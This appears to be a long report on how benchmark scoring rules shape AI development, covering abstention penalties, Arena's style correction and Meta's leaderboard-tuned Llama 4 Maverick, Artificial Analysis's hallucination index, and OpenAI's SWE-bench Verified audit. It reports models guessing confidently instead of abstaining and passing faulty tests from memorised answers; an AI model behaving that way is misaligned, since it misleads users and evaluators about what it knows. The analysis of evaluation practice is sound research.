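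Other researchers dispute how much this explains. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) applied smooth metrics, including the Brier score, to two multiple-choice benchmarks and found that models still began to improve only after their error at predicting text fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that some tasks show jumps whichever metric is used, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures. The metric probably explains many of the reported jumps, but not all.

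In the simple digit example, both metrics always rank models in the same order, unlike the two rules for faster code, but they differ in how easily researchers can see early progress. If a team raises its model's chance of getting each digit right from 50% to 60%, the model makes a fifth fewer digit errors, but its share of fully correct answers rises only from 3% to 8%, a gain that could go undetected in a small test. An all-or-nothing metric might lead a team to drop a useful idea, although Schaeffer and colleagues didn't study whether this happens.

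### Right answers in the wrong format

Exact matching can also penalise an answer for its spelling. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) rewrote 12 correct answers from DROP, a reading test, using another regional spelling or date order, such as "21 April" for "April 21". Under exact matching, the originals all got full marks, but only a third of the rewritten versions did. DROP's second metric, which gives credit for each matching word, averaged 77.2% on the rewritten answers. Every reordered date got full credit on this metric, so all the lost marks came from spelling.

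The effect depended on the metric. On 33 similar pairs from TruthfulQA, rewriting lowered the answers' similarity to the reference answers, but the result usually stayed the same under a rule that scored only whether an answer was closer to a true reference than to a false one.

Nayeem and Rafiei tested the scoring programs on prepared answers rather than model outputs, and we can't tell from 12 pairs how often such cases affect a real DROP score. When they do affect it, a developer can raise the score by making a model write American English, without improving its reading.

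### Which benchmarks give credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom were at OpenAI, ran the most detailed experiments on error penalties. They surveyed ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards as they stood in June 2025: Stanford's HELM Capabilities, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists nine benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining. They include multiple-choice tests such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two sets of mathematics problems, and SWE-bench, where an agent that admits it can't find a repair scores the same as one that submits a broken one. The exception is WildBench, on which a language model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. But its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors,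 so a plausible guess could score higher than "I don't know".

The survey covers only ten benchmarks, and its results depend on the choice of leaderboards. HELM also has a safety leaderboard, for example, which includes a bias test where "I don't know" is often the right answer. But companies were quoting these ten, among others, when they released models, so they are a reasonable guide to what developers were competing on.

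### A check that lowers accuracy

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether the scoring rule could discourage developers from using a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers a question twice, independently, and checks whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one; otherwise it abstains. They tried the method in February 2026 with four leading models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

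The prompt contained only the question in one condition and also stated the scoring rule in the other. The table shows the average score per question, where a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer either 0 or −1.

| | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, one-point penalty | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | **0.71** | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
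| with check | 0.61 | **0.52** | **0.73** | **0.55** |
| GPT-5 | **0.49** | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| with check | 0.42 | **0.28** | **0.51** | **0.30** |
| Grok 4 | **0.49** | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| with check | 0.36 | **0.21** | **0.51** | **0.26** |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | **0.37** | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| with check | 0.34 | **0.14** | **0.47** | **0.17** |

The check lowered accuracy (the first column) for every model, but it removed many more wrong answers than right ones. For Gemini, the share of wrong answers (the difference between the first two columns) fell from about 28% to 9%, while the share of right answers fell from 71% to 61%. A developer who reported only accuracy would have had a reason to leave the check out.

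With a one-point penalty, the check raised every model's score whether or not the prompt stated the rule, so the penalty alone removes the reason to avoid the check. By these rounded figures, a penalty of just over half a point would have been enough for all four models.

Stating the rule in the prompt changed the models' answers. Without the check, Grok 4's score under the penalty rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the prompt explained the scoring. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions when the prompt gave no rule, and its accuracy rose by nine points when it was told there was no penalty.

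The third column is weaker evidence for the check than it looks. The stated rule there was never to abstain, so the experiment instead had the model pick the better of its two answers. The gains of one or two points in that column come from a second try, not from caution.

In these results, Claude ranked last by accuracy but second when the same answers lost a point for each error. Once the prompt stated the penalty, the other models became more cautious and Claude was last again. Re-scoring old answers can therefore be misleading, although the gaps between the lower three models were small in the second column and Kalai and colleagues didn't intend a controlled comparison of the models.

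All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 or 9 points and no check, each model scored below zero and would have done better by abstaining on every question.

### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

A comparison of two smaller OpenAI models gives an even clearer example of accuracy favouring the less reliable system.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
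| GPT-5-mini, rule not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, rule not stated | **20.6%** | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that errors cost nothing | **21.8%** | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told that errors cost nothing | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini scores 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini on plain accuracy, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. A penalty of less than a tenth of a point per error would reverse the order. Telling both models that wrong guesses carry no penalty also reverses it, because GPT-5-mini then guesses too and is slightly more accurate. This suggests that GPT-5-mini scored lower on the ordinary test because it abstained, not because it knew less.

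### The proposal to state the rule

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rule in each prompt and testing models under several penalties, because no single penalty suits every use. For example, inventing the meaning of an acronym does little harm, but overstating a lift's weight limit could be dangerous. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares stated penalties to those in some school examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, which deducted marks for wrong answers and said so in the instructions.

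Some experiments describe the rule to the model as a reward for abstaining instead of a deduction for errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.75, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. This creates the same incentive as a three-point penalty for errors, because the two scales differ only in their zero point and the size of their units.

One weakness of the proposal, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that real users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers. A developer could train a model to follow stated rules perfectly and still leave it guessing in ordinary conversation. Tests that don't state the rule are closer to normal use, but they require someone to decide how serious each error is.

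### Whether models obey a stated rule

A stated scoring rule can work only if the model applies it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models do so, using 12 versions of four small open models taken from different stages of training. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording with different thresholds for answering. Half of them also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average share of 500 questions on which the models abstained.

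| | No rule stated | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a very large effect, but changing the threshold had almost none. Without the line, models abstained slightly less often when the rule required more certainty. A model that follows the rule should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one, but one version did this on 40% of the questions.

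The models' poor knowledge of their own abilities can't fully explain this. In a separate test, Moon told each model the probability that its answer was right. A model told 80% should answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

Larger open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also changed their abstention rates by at most about five percentage points. The leading commercial models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did respond to the threshold, so this ability may come with size or better training. A high abstention rate is still poor evidence that a model is following the rule, because a single line about the format can produce it.

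Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested announced payoffs on GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B. In their main prompt, they offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, which makes answering worthwhile above 70% confidence. They also asked the model to state its confidence and gave it some principles about honesty. The share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 97% to 56%, and the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%.

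The payoff for abstaining had more influence than the other parts of the prompt. This fits Moon's results if models respond to being allowed and rewarded for abstaining but respond little to the size of the reward. Simply telling models that they could say "I don't know" had erratic effects. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the questions, and Llama answered almost none.

### Training with a reward for abstaining

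A developer can also use the scoring rule as the reward in training. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, with reinforcement learning on about 8,000 examples. On multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. The reward for abstaining, r, varied between training runs. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model's chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

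| Reward for abstaining | Should answer above | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0% | 61 / 39 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7% | 60 / 33 / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78% | 56 / 27 / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48 / 10 / 41% |

Abstention changed in the direction that incentive theory predicts. With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, even a random choice among four options breaks even, and neither model abstained. With a reward of 0.3, Granite abstained on every question, which is a sensible policy for a model that gets fewer than half the questions right and can't distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

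The training was less successful at teaching the models when to abstain. Before training, Qwen answered 65% of questions correctly and 27% incorrectly when "I don't know" was among the options. Training with the highest reward lowered both figures by about 17 points. The answers it stopped giving were right about half the time, so its score would hardly have changed under a plain one-point penalty for wrong answers. After training with a reward of 0, Qwen scored 29 points under that training rule, down from 38 before training. Jha and colleagues tested the trained models on only about 100 questions, so differences of this size could be chance.

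On open-ended mathematics problems, the reward for abstaining did not change how often Granite abstained. The model almost never said "I don't know", so training had nothing to reinforce. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained it on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After further training with the reward, it abstained on 39% of the problems. The share of problems it got wrong fell from 50% to 26%, and the share it got right fell from 50% to 35%.

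Moon had similar difficulty training the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to follow stated thresholds. After training with thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. After training with four thresholds, it answered more at 30% than at 50%. But when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words, both trained versions went back to answering more than 90% of questions at a 75% threshold, where they otherwise answered hardly any.

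A filter outside the model was more predictable. Moon estimated each answer's chance of being right from the model's own judgement of it, corrected with labelled examples. The filter withheld any answer whose estimate was below the threshold. The share of questions answered fell from 46% to 17% to 4% as the threshold rose from 50% to 75% to 90%. But when the labelled examples came from a different set of questions, the filter could do worse than abstaining every time.

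### What a laboratory would do

These experiments give good evidence that a scoring rule can change which system wins, and that stating a rule or training with it can change how a system behaves. But in all of them the experimenters decided what to try. Kalai and colleagues, for example, chose the consistency check and applied it to finished models. A laboratory with the same scores would have to weigh the check's gain against the cost of answering every question twice and comparing the results. It might prefer to spend the money on a larger model or more training data, which could raise its score with or without a penalty.

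The poor results from small models suggest that a penalty could create real research problems, such as how to make a model's caution match a stated threshold. But an experiment on finished models can't show whether a laboratory would assign people to those problems.

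## How companies respond to live leaderboards

On a live leaderboard, companies choose how to respond to a scoring rule, and outsiders can compare each new model with the one before. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by visitors' votes and has tried since 2024 to separate the effect of style from that of content. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, has given models credit in its Intelligence Index since January 2026 for not making up answers.

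### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Arena types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena could rank models by how often they win, but a model could then do well by meeting weak opponents. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, it instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength β. The chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two strengths:

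P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(β_B − β_A)).

Arena estimates the model strengths that best fit all the votes, so beating a strong model counts for more than beating a weak one. It then converts these strengths to a scale on which a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51%.

Anything that wins votes raises the rating, even if it has little to do with whether the answer is right.

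### Discounting length and formatting

In August 2024 LMSYS, the group that then ran Arena, tried to explain why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four measures of style to the Bradley-Terry model: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The measure for length was based on

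(length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B).

The adjustment is therefore almost zero when an answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) is compared with one of 500, but large when an answer of 40 tokens is compared with one of 20. Each style measure has its own coefficient, which accounts for that measure's apparent effect on the votes. The new ratings estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

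Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, about eight times that of any kind of formatting. The table shows some rank changes, overall and on a harder set of prompts. Several models share a rank because Arena counted close ratings as ties.

| Model | All prompts, before | All prompts, after | Hard prompts, before | Hard prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
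| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August 2024) | 6 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

Correcting scores for length may also remove some of the credit for quality, because a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and planned randomised trials.

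These changes came from re-scoring old votes, so they don't show how developers responded. A later post from Arena, then called LMArena, hints at a response. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* observed that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, and added corrections for emoji count and tone. If developers were trying to raise their scores, we would expect a shift like this towards styles that the first correction had missed. But companies also train models on human ratings they collect themselves, which could make the models warmer without anyone thinking about Arena.

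### Twenty-seven versions of one model

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entered Arena in second place, and some users were puzzled because they preferred models ranked below it. The version on Arena differed from the one Meta had released. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena called the version it had ranked "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the released version to the site.

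This is unusually direct evidence that a company adapted a model to a leaderboard's metric, but adapting one version takes much less work than changing a research programme.

Singh and colleagues then showed how much private testing companies had done. They combined records of about two million contests with a sample they collected themselves between January and March 2025. They found 27 unreleased Meta models on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had 10 unreleased models on the main leaderboard. A company could test many versions and publish only the rating of the one it released.

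Choosing the highest-rated of several versions raises a rating partly through luck. A new entry with few votes typically has a standard error of 11 points. If a company entered 27 identical copies of a model with that standard error, the best copy would be rated about 22 points too high on average, by a rough calculation. Actual versions also differ in how much voters like them, and the company keeps the most popular.

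Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cohere, a company with models on Arena, tested both identical copies and different versions of Cohere's models there. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlapped in both pairs, so even the larger gap could be partly luck.

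The size of the advantage from testing multiple versions is in dispute. A simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* put it at roughly 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. LMArena estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrank to nothing as new votes came in.

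New votes would correct a rating that came from luck, but they would only confirm a version's real popularity with voters. LMArena considers it a benefit when companies find such a version, because the leaderboard has helped them identify their best model. But Maverick's reception suggests that the version Arena's voters like best isn't always the one other users would choose.

Companies also get data from Arena, because their models receive the questions that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. They also trained a model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts like those on Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that a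 language model judges ArenaHard, so the result may not hold for human votes. The experiment makes it plausible that training for Arena can improve a model's results there without making it better in general, but it can't show whether OpenAI or Google trained on the data they received.

### What Arena changed afterwards

Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish the score of every version tested and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. LMArena agreed to neither in its reply. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that testing was open to every company, and it promised to state explicitly that anyone could test several versions. It also promised to mark retired models and, if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, to label the rating "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

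The provisional label deals with luck, but companies can still pick the version that voters like best. Willison had similarly complained that Arena's first response ignored the incentive to enter dozens of models and publish only one.

Arena has since changed other parts of its scoring rule. It now lists each model's rank with the best and worst ranks that the margins of error allow, which makes it harder to present a tiny lead as a clear win. In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began to count votes from contests inserted into ordinary chats with a single model. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier replies, so Arena corrected for both. In July, Arena added a separate ranking for factual accuracy, according to its *Product Changelog*.

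Arena changed two of its scores for agents. Its "steerability" score used to measure how well a model fixed a mistake after a user had corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right the first time earned none. Since 30 September 2026, the score has counted every reply that Arena can judge. On 12 October, Arena made a similar change to its score for command-line work, which now measures how often errors happen instead of recovery from them. Under the old rules, developers had little reason to prevent mistakes. Arena made the first change because the newest models needed fewer corrections and got no credit for it, so here too the models improved before the rule changed. Both changes are too recent to have visibly affected new models.

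### A point off for each wrong answer

Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test, in November 2025. The launch post, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), repeated Kalai and colleagues' argument that tests that don't penalize errors encourage guessing.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *AA-Omniscience*. It had 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and models had to answer from memory. The prompt told them that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model graded each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The main score was

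100 × (right − wrong)/(all questions).

A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention or a partly right answer earns 0. DARPA's air travel tests used an equivalent rule in 1991, with the same 50% threshold for answering.

Artificial Analysis also publishes the hallucination rate:

wrong/(wrong + partly right + not attempted).

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so it isn't the share of all its answers that are wrong. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 86%. It gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43%, or about 37% of all questions.

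In the first results, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 4.8 points, although it answered 36% of the questions correctly and Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39%. Its hallucination rate was 48%, compared with 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. A model that abstained on every question would have come fourth, but no model came close to doing this, and even the one that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggested that a later version could lower the penalty for wrong answers to half a point.

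### From a separate test to part of an index

In January 2026 Artificial Analysis added the test to its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of results on about ten benchmarks. The index counted accuracy and "non-hallucination" (1 minus the hallucination rate) as separate components instead of using the net score. VentureBeat reported the weights for version 4.0, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the later ones.

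| Index version | Date | Weight of accuracy | Weight of non-hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January 2026 | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | 8% | 4% |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | October 2026 | 10% | 5% |

Version 5 kept these weights but changed much of the rest of the index. It added harder tests of coding and science and removed three older benchmarks. It also replaced AA-Omniscience with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones.

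Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12 at this revision. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model with 46, although its developer had promised the weights but not yet released them. The best models already available to download scored 32, which is 26 points behind the leader.

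A jump this large at a revision comes mainly from the new scoring rule and tests, and doesn't mean that open-weight models had fallen behind. Harder and less familiar tasks seem to explain the jump better than tuning, though developers of open-weight models may have tuned them more closely to public tests. In September, when private test material made up 40% of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) said that this material reduced laboratories' ability to game the results, and version 5 raised the share to 60%. But the gap was widest on two public tests, HLE-Diamond, a set of expert questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks for agents. By calculation, these account for about 7 of the 12 points between Kimi and Claude Opus 5.5. Developers of open-weight models who want to catch up on the index now have more reason to work on scientific tasks.

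### When a guess raises the index

The index combines accuracy with the hallucination rate, so it creates a different incentive to guess than the net score does. Artificial Analysis doesn't state a threshold for guessing, but readers can calculate it from the weights.

Suppose a model with accuracy a and hallucination rate h answers one more of n questions instead of abstaining, with probability p of being right. On average, its accuracy rises by p/n and its hallucination rate by (1 − p + ph)/(n(1 − a)). The term ph appears because a right answer also shrinks the group of questions on which the rate is based. Since accuracy has twice the weight of non-hallucination, the guess raises the index only if

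2p > (1 − p + ph)/(1 − a), which means p > 1/(2(1 − a) + 1 − h).

With a = 0.6 and h = 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.3, or about 0.77. For example, a model with 600 right answers, 200 wrong ones and 200 abstentions on 1,000 questions contributes 8.500 points to the index. If it answers ten of the questions it had abstained on and gets seven right, its contribution falls to 8.487. If it gets eight right, its contribution rises to 8.503.

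The next table compares the thresholds for this model under different rules, ignoring partly right answers.

| Scoring rule | Guess only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 0% |
| AA-Omniscience net score | 50% |
| Index since June 2026 | 77% |
| Index from January to June 2026 | no guess helps |

With January's equal weights, the formula gives 1.11, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Even replacing an abstention with an answer that was certain to be right would have lowered this model's score, because the same 200 errors would have been a larger share of the questions it did not answer correctly. A model that abstained on everything would have earned the full 6.25 points for non-hallucination, while GPT-5.5 earned about 4.4 for both components combined.

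The 2-to-1 weighting reduced this problem without removing it. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it was wrong on 12% of the questions and had a hallucination rate of about 57%. If it correctly answered another 1% of the questions instead of abstaining, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose about 0.14 for non-hallucination. If it instead corrected its wrong answers on 1% of the questions, both components would improve. The 0.04-point difference in the first case is too small for any sensible developer to hide correct answers, but for a model that already knows a lot, the index gives much more credit for removing errors than for answering the questions it now skips.

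### Hallucination rates since late 2025

The table shows results for successive models on the original version of AA-Omniscience. The January results come from VentureBeat's report on Artificial Analysis's results, and most of the April results come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026). Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the September results and the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 was calculated from its net score on Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience* page, and all figures in the last column were also calculated.

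| Model | Results from | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Google** | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2026 | 54% | 88% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 55% | 50% | 22% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 50% | 15% | 8% |
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.1 | January 2026 | not given | 51% | not given |
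| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 63% | 51% | 19% |
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 43% | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 46% | 36% | 20% |

Google's rate fell steeply from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro, as wrong answers nearly halved while accuracy stayed about the same. A stricter threshold for answering would normally have reduced the number of right answers too, so Google had probably also improved the model's knowledge or its ability to detect when an answer was likely to be wrong.

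The next step, to Gemini 4 Argon, looks more like a trade. The model got 5% fewer of the questions right than its predecessor and about 15% fewer wrong. This would be a decline under plain accuracy, but it added about 1.25 points to Google's index score. Argon tied with GPT-6 Astra at 53 points overall, but would have been about two and a half points behind if the whole 15% weight had gone to accuracy.

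xAI's rate also dropped, from 64% for Grok 4 to 17% for Grok 4.20 in April 2026. OpenAI's went down, up and down again.

On version 1.1 of the test, Gemini 4 Argon and the newer Gemini 4 Carbon both have a hallucination rate of 4%. Argon's rate was 15% on the old version, but the drop isn't necessarily progress. Artificial Analysis had corrected faulty and ambiguous questions, on which a grader could have marked good answers wrong, and Google may have changed the model since September. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on the new version despite a hallucination rate of about 57%, because it answers so many more questions correctly than other models that few are left for it to get wrong.

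### Did the index lower the rates?

Gemini 3.1 Pro came out by about February 2026, roughly three months after AA-Omniscience and within two months of the benchmark's inclusion in the index. Google could have responded to the benchmark in that time by changing how readily the model answers, although it may have begun the work earlier.

Other companies' results fit less well with the idea that the index led companies to reduce hallucination. Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates in the first published AA-Omniscience results, but they were trained before the test existed. OpenAI's highest rate came in April, when non-hallucination had its largest weight in the index, even though the best-known proposal for penalising errors was written mostly by OpenAI researchers. GPT-5.5 scored about two points less than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the two AA-Omniscience components, but still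 led the index by three points because it did better on other tests. A company in that position has little reason to make its model more cautious to improve its rank.

Artificial Analysis attributes Argon's higher index score partly to fewer hallucinations, but that doesn't explain why Google reduced them. Google had reasons besides the score, since customers in law, medicine and finance can't easily use a model that invents facts. Jackson and colleagues also point out that a model that can detect gaps in its knowledge makes better use of search and other tools, because it can call them when they are needed. Google was trying to improve its agents at the same time, and Argon did far better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on agent tests. That work may be part of the reason Argon hallucinates less.

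The comparison is less certain because Artificial Analysis used three different models as graders over this period. When it introduced the latest grader in August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models' index scores changed by less than a point. But non-hallucination then made up only 4% of the index, so a change of several percentage points in the hallucination rate would barely have affected a model's score.

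Publicity for a low hallucination rate may matter more to companies than the rate's small weight in the index. When Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026, the headline of Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) said that benchmarks showed the model was the least likely to hallucinate. A company can advertise that result whatever its model's overall rank. The rate is a poor headline score by itself, though, because a model can score well by answering very few questions. On one version of the list, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably abstained on most questions.

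A lower hallucination rate on this test also may not carry over to ordinary use, because the test's prompt encourages models to admit ignorance and most users' prompts don't. In April The Decoder reported results from BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that sound plausible but make no sense, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in a program will affect customer retention. Claude models were best at objecting to the questions, while OpenAI's and Google's tended to answer them confidently. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a much lower hallucination rate than Gemini 3 Pro, was already out by then, but The Decoder didn't give separate results for the two.

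## Who sets scoring rules and who can change them

Artificial Analysis changed the weights in its Intelligence Index in June 2026 and again in September without needing anyone else's agreement. A consortium of competing companies would have had to negotiate such a change, and a government agency might have faced a formal appeal.

| Maintainer | Who decides | Who pays | Notice of a change | How to contest a result |
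|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic organisers, such as WMT's | The organisers | Universities, grants and sponsors | Rules for each year's contest | Write to the organisers or publish a criticism |
| MLCommons | Working groups of members | Mainly members, through fees | Rules fixed before each round | Object while entrants review one another's results |
| Commercial rankers, such as Artificial Analysis | The company | Customers and investors | Usually an announcement with the new version | Complain to the company or in public |
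| AI companies with their own tests | The company | The company | A blog post or paper | Criticise the test or use another |
| Non-profit evaluators, such as Epoch AI | The staff | Donors and clients, sometimes AI companies | A changelog | Report errors to the staff |
| Public bodies, such as NIST | Officials, often after consulting entrants | Taxpayers | A published test plan | Appeal formally, in some programmes |

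MLCommons, a consortium of chip makers, cloud companies and universities, has the most formal procedure for reviewing results. It runs a safety test for language models and MLPerf, which measures how fast computers train and run AI models. MLPerf entrants check one another's submissions before publication, and as competitors they have both the expertise and the motive to catch violations. But many of the people who write the rules also have products to sell, so a change that would make several members' chips look slow may get little support.

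Academic organisers usually have less at stake commercially, but they control only the scoring of their own contests. WMT's organisers could decide that people would rate every translation system entered, but they couldn't stop researchers from reporting BLEU in their own papers.

An AI company's own test can become part of another organization's ranking. Artificial Analysis's index includes a version of GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, so the scores of OpenAI's competitors depend partly on tasks that OpenAI chose.

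### OpenAI and SWE-bench

SWE-bench began in 2023 as an academic benchmark. Each task gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and a program runs hidden tests on the model's repair. Some of these tests rejected correct repairs, which made models look weaker than they were. This mattered to OpenAI because a score that was too low could hide a risk. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company's safety policy used software engineering ability in judging whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for autonomy.

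OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people checking each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Companies soon quoted their results on it when they released models.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One test passed only if the repair contained a function called "get_annotation", a name the bug report didn't mention. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the task description left out.

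The audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble solving, so the share of faulty tasks is probably much lower across all 500 than among those audited. But the 82 faulty tasks it found alone make up 16% of the benchmark. If no legitimate repair could pass them, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the record was already 80.9%.

Models could sometimes pass a faulty test because they had seen the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning showed that it had memorized which version of the software introduced an option the tests required. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some tasks or their official fixes from memory.

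OpenAI had a commercial interest in this decision, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record. OpenAI's evidence is still convincing, because anyone can check the faulty tasks it published and because it first noticed the memorisation in its own models. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation.

But it couldn't make anyone else switch. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but still describes its own evaluations there, which use 484 of the 500 tasks. Epoch substantially upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so its older and newer scores on the benchmark may not be comparable.

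### FrontierMath's funding and its errors

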